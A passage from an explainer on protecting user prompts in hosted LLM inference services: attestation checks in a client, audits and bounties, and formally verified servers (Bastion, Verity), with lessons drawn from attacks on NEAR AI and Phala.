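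A client helps only if it refuses to send the prompt when a check fails. The registry describes an addition to hermes-agent, an open-source agent program, that works this way. For each model, it keeps an approved list of the hashes of the application's configuration and operating system, along with the public key of the key service. When the provider changes any of these, the program stops sending prompts until someone reviews the new values. It also compares the model's name with the one requested. On 5 May, this caught a service answering with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B when the client had asked for DeepSeek-V3.1.

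The drawback is that routine updates interrupt the service. NEAR AI released dozens of images between July and November, and somebody has to review each one that a client's model uses. A reviewer under pressure to restore service may approve the new hashes without reading the code, which would make the check nearly worthless. This approach also couldn't have detected the attack on NEAR AI, because every hash was correct.

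Paid audits and bug bounties would give people a reason to finish the work that volunteers started. A bounty hunter who had noticed the unprotected routes would have earned more by finding a way to reach them. But an audit covers only the version it examined, and these services change every few weeks or more often. Paying for reports also wouldn't be enough, because in both cases outsiders had published warnings months before the attacks. The fixes, setting a password and switching to the production operating system, were small jobs. Providers need someone whose job is to read such reports and act on them.

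Formal verification offers stronger assurance than a review that looks for bugs. Researchers write a mathematical proof that a program can't behave in certain ways, whatever input it receives. Kang presents two early attempts to do this for zero data retention.

Bastion, the first, proves properties of an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. The proof covers the compiled program and any weights in the supported Llama 2 7B layout. It shows that the program can't create, change or delete files and can write only to one private channel, so it can't save a prompt to a log. Bastion doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

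The researchers designed the second service, Verity, for verification. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. Its proof covers the model's calculations as well as privacy. A successful answer can depend only on the current request and the approved model, and it must return through the encrypted connection of the client that sent the request.

Kang gives a two-user example of why ordinary memory safety isn't enough. Alice sends a medical record, and the server leaves part of it in the KV cache. If the server reads those leftover entries while answering Bob, it could reveal Alice's information even though every memory access is valid. Verity's proof rules this out by showing that the memory's earlier contents can't affect Bob's answer.

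Both systems are far smaller than the servers in commercial use. A proof could have prevented the attack on NEAR AI only if it had covered SGLang's administrative routes or the proxy in front of them, as well as the code that runs the model. Users would also need attestation to confirm that the machine was running the verified program. At Phala, the server was in a bypass mode, so a proof about the production software would have helped only if clients had refused to connect.
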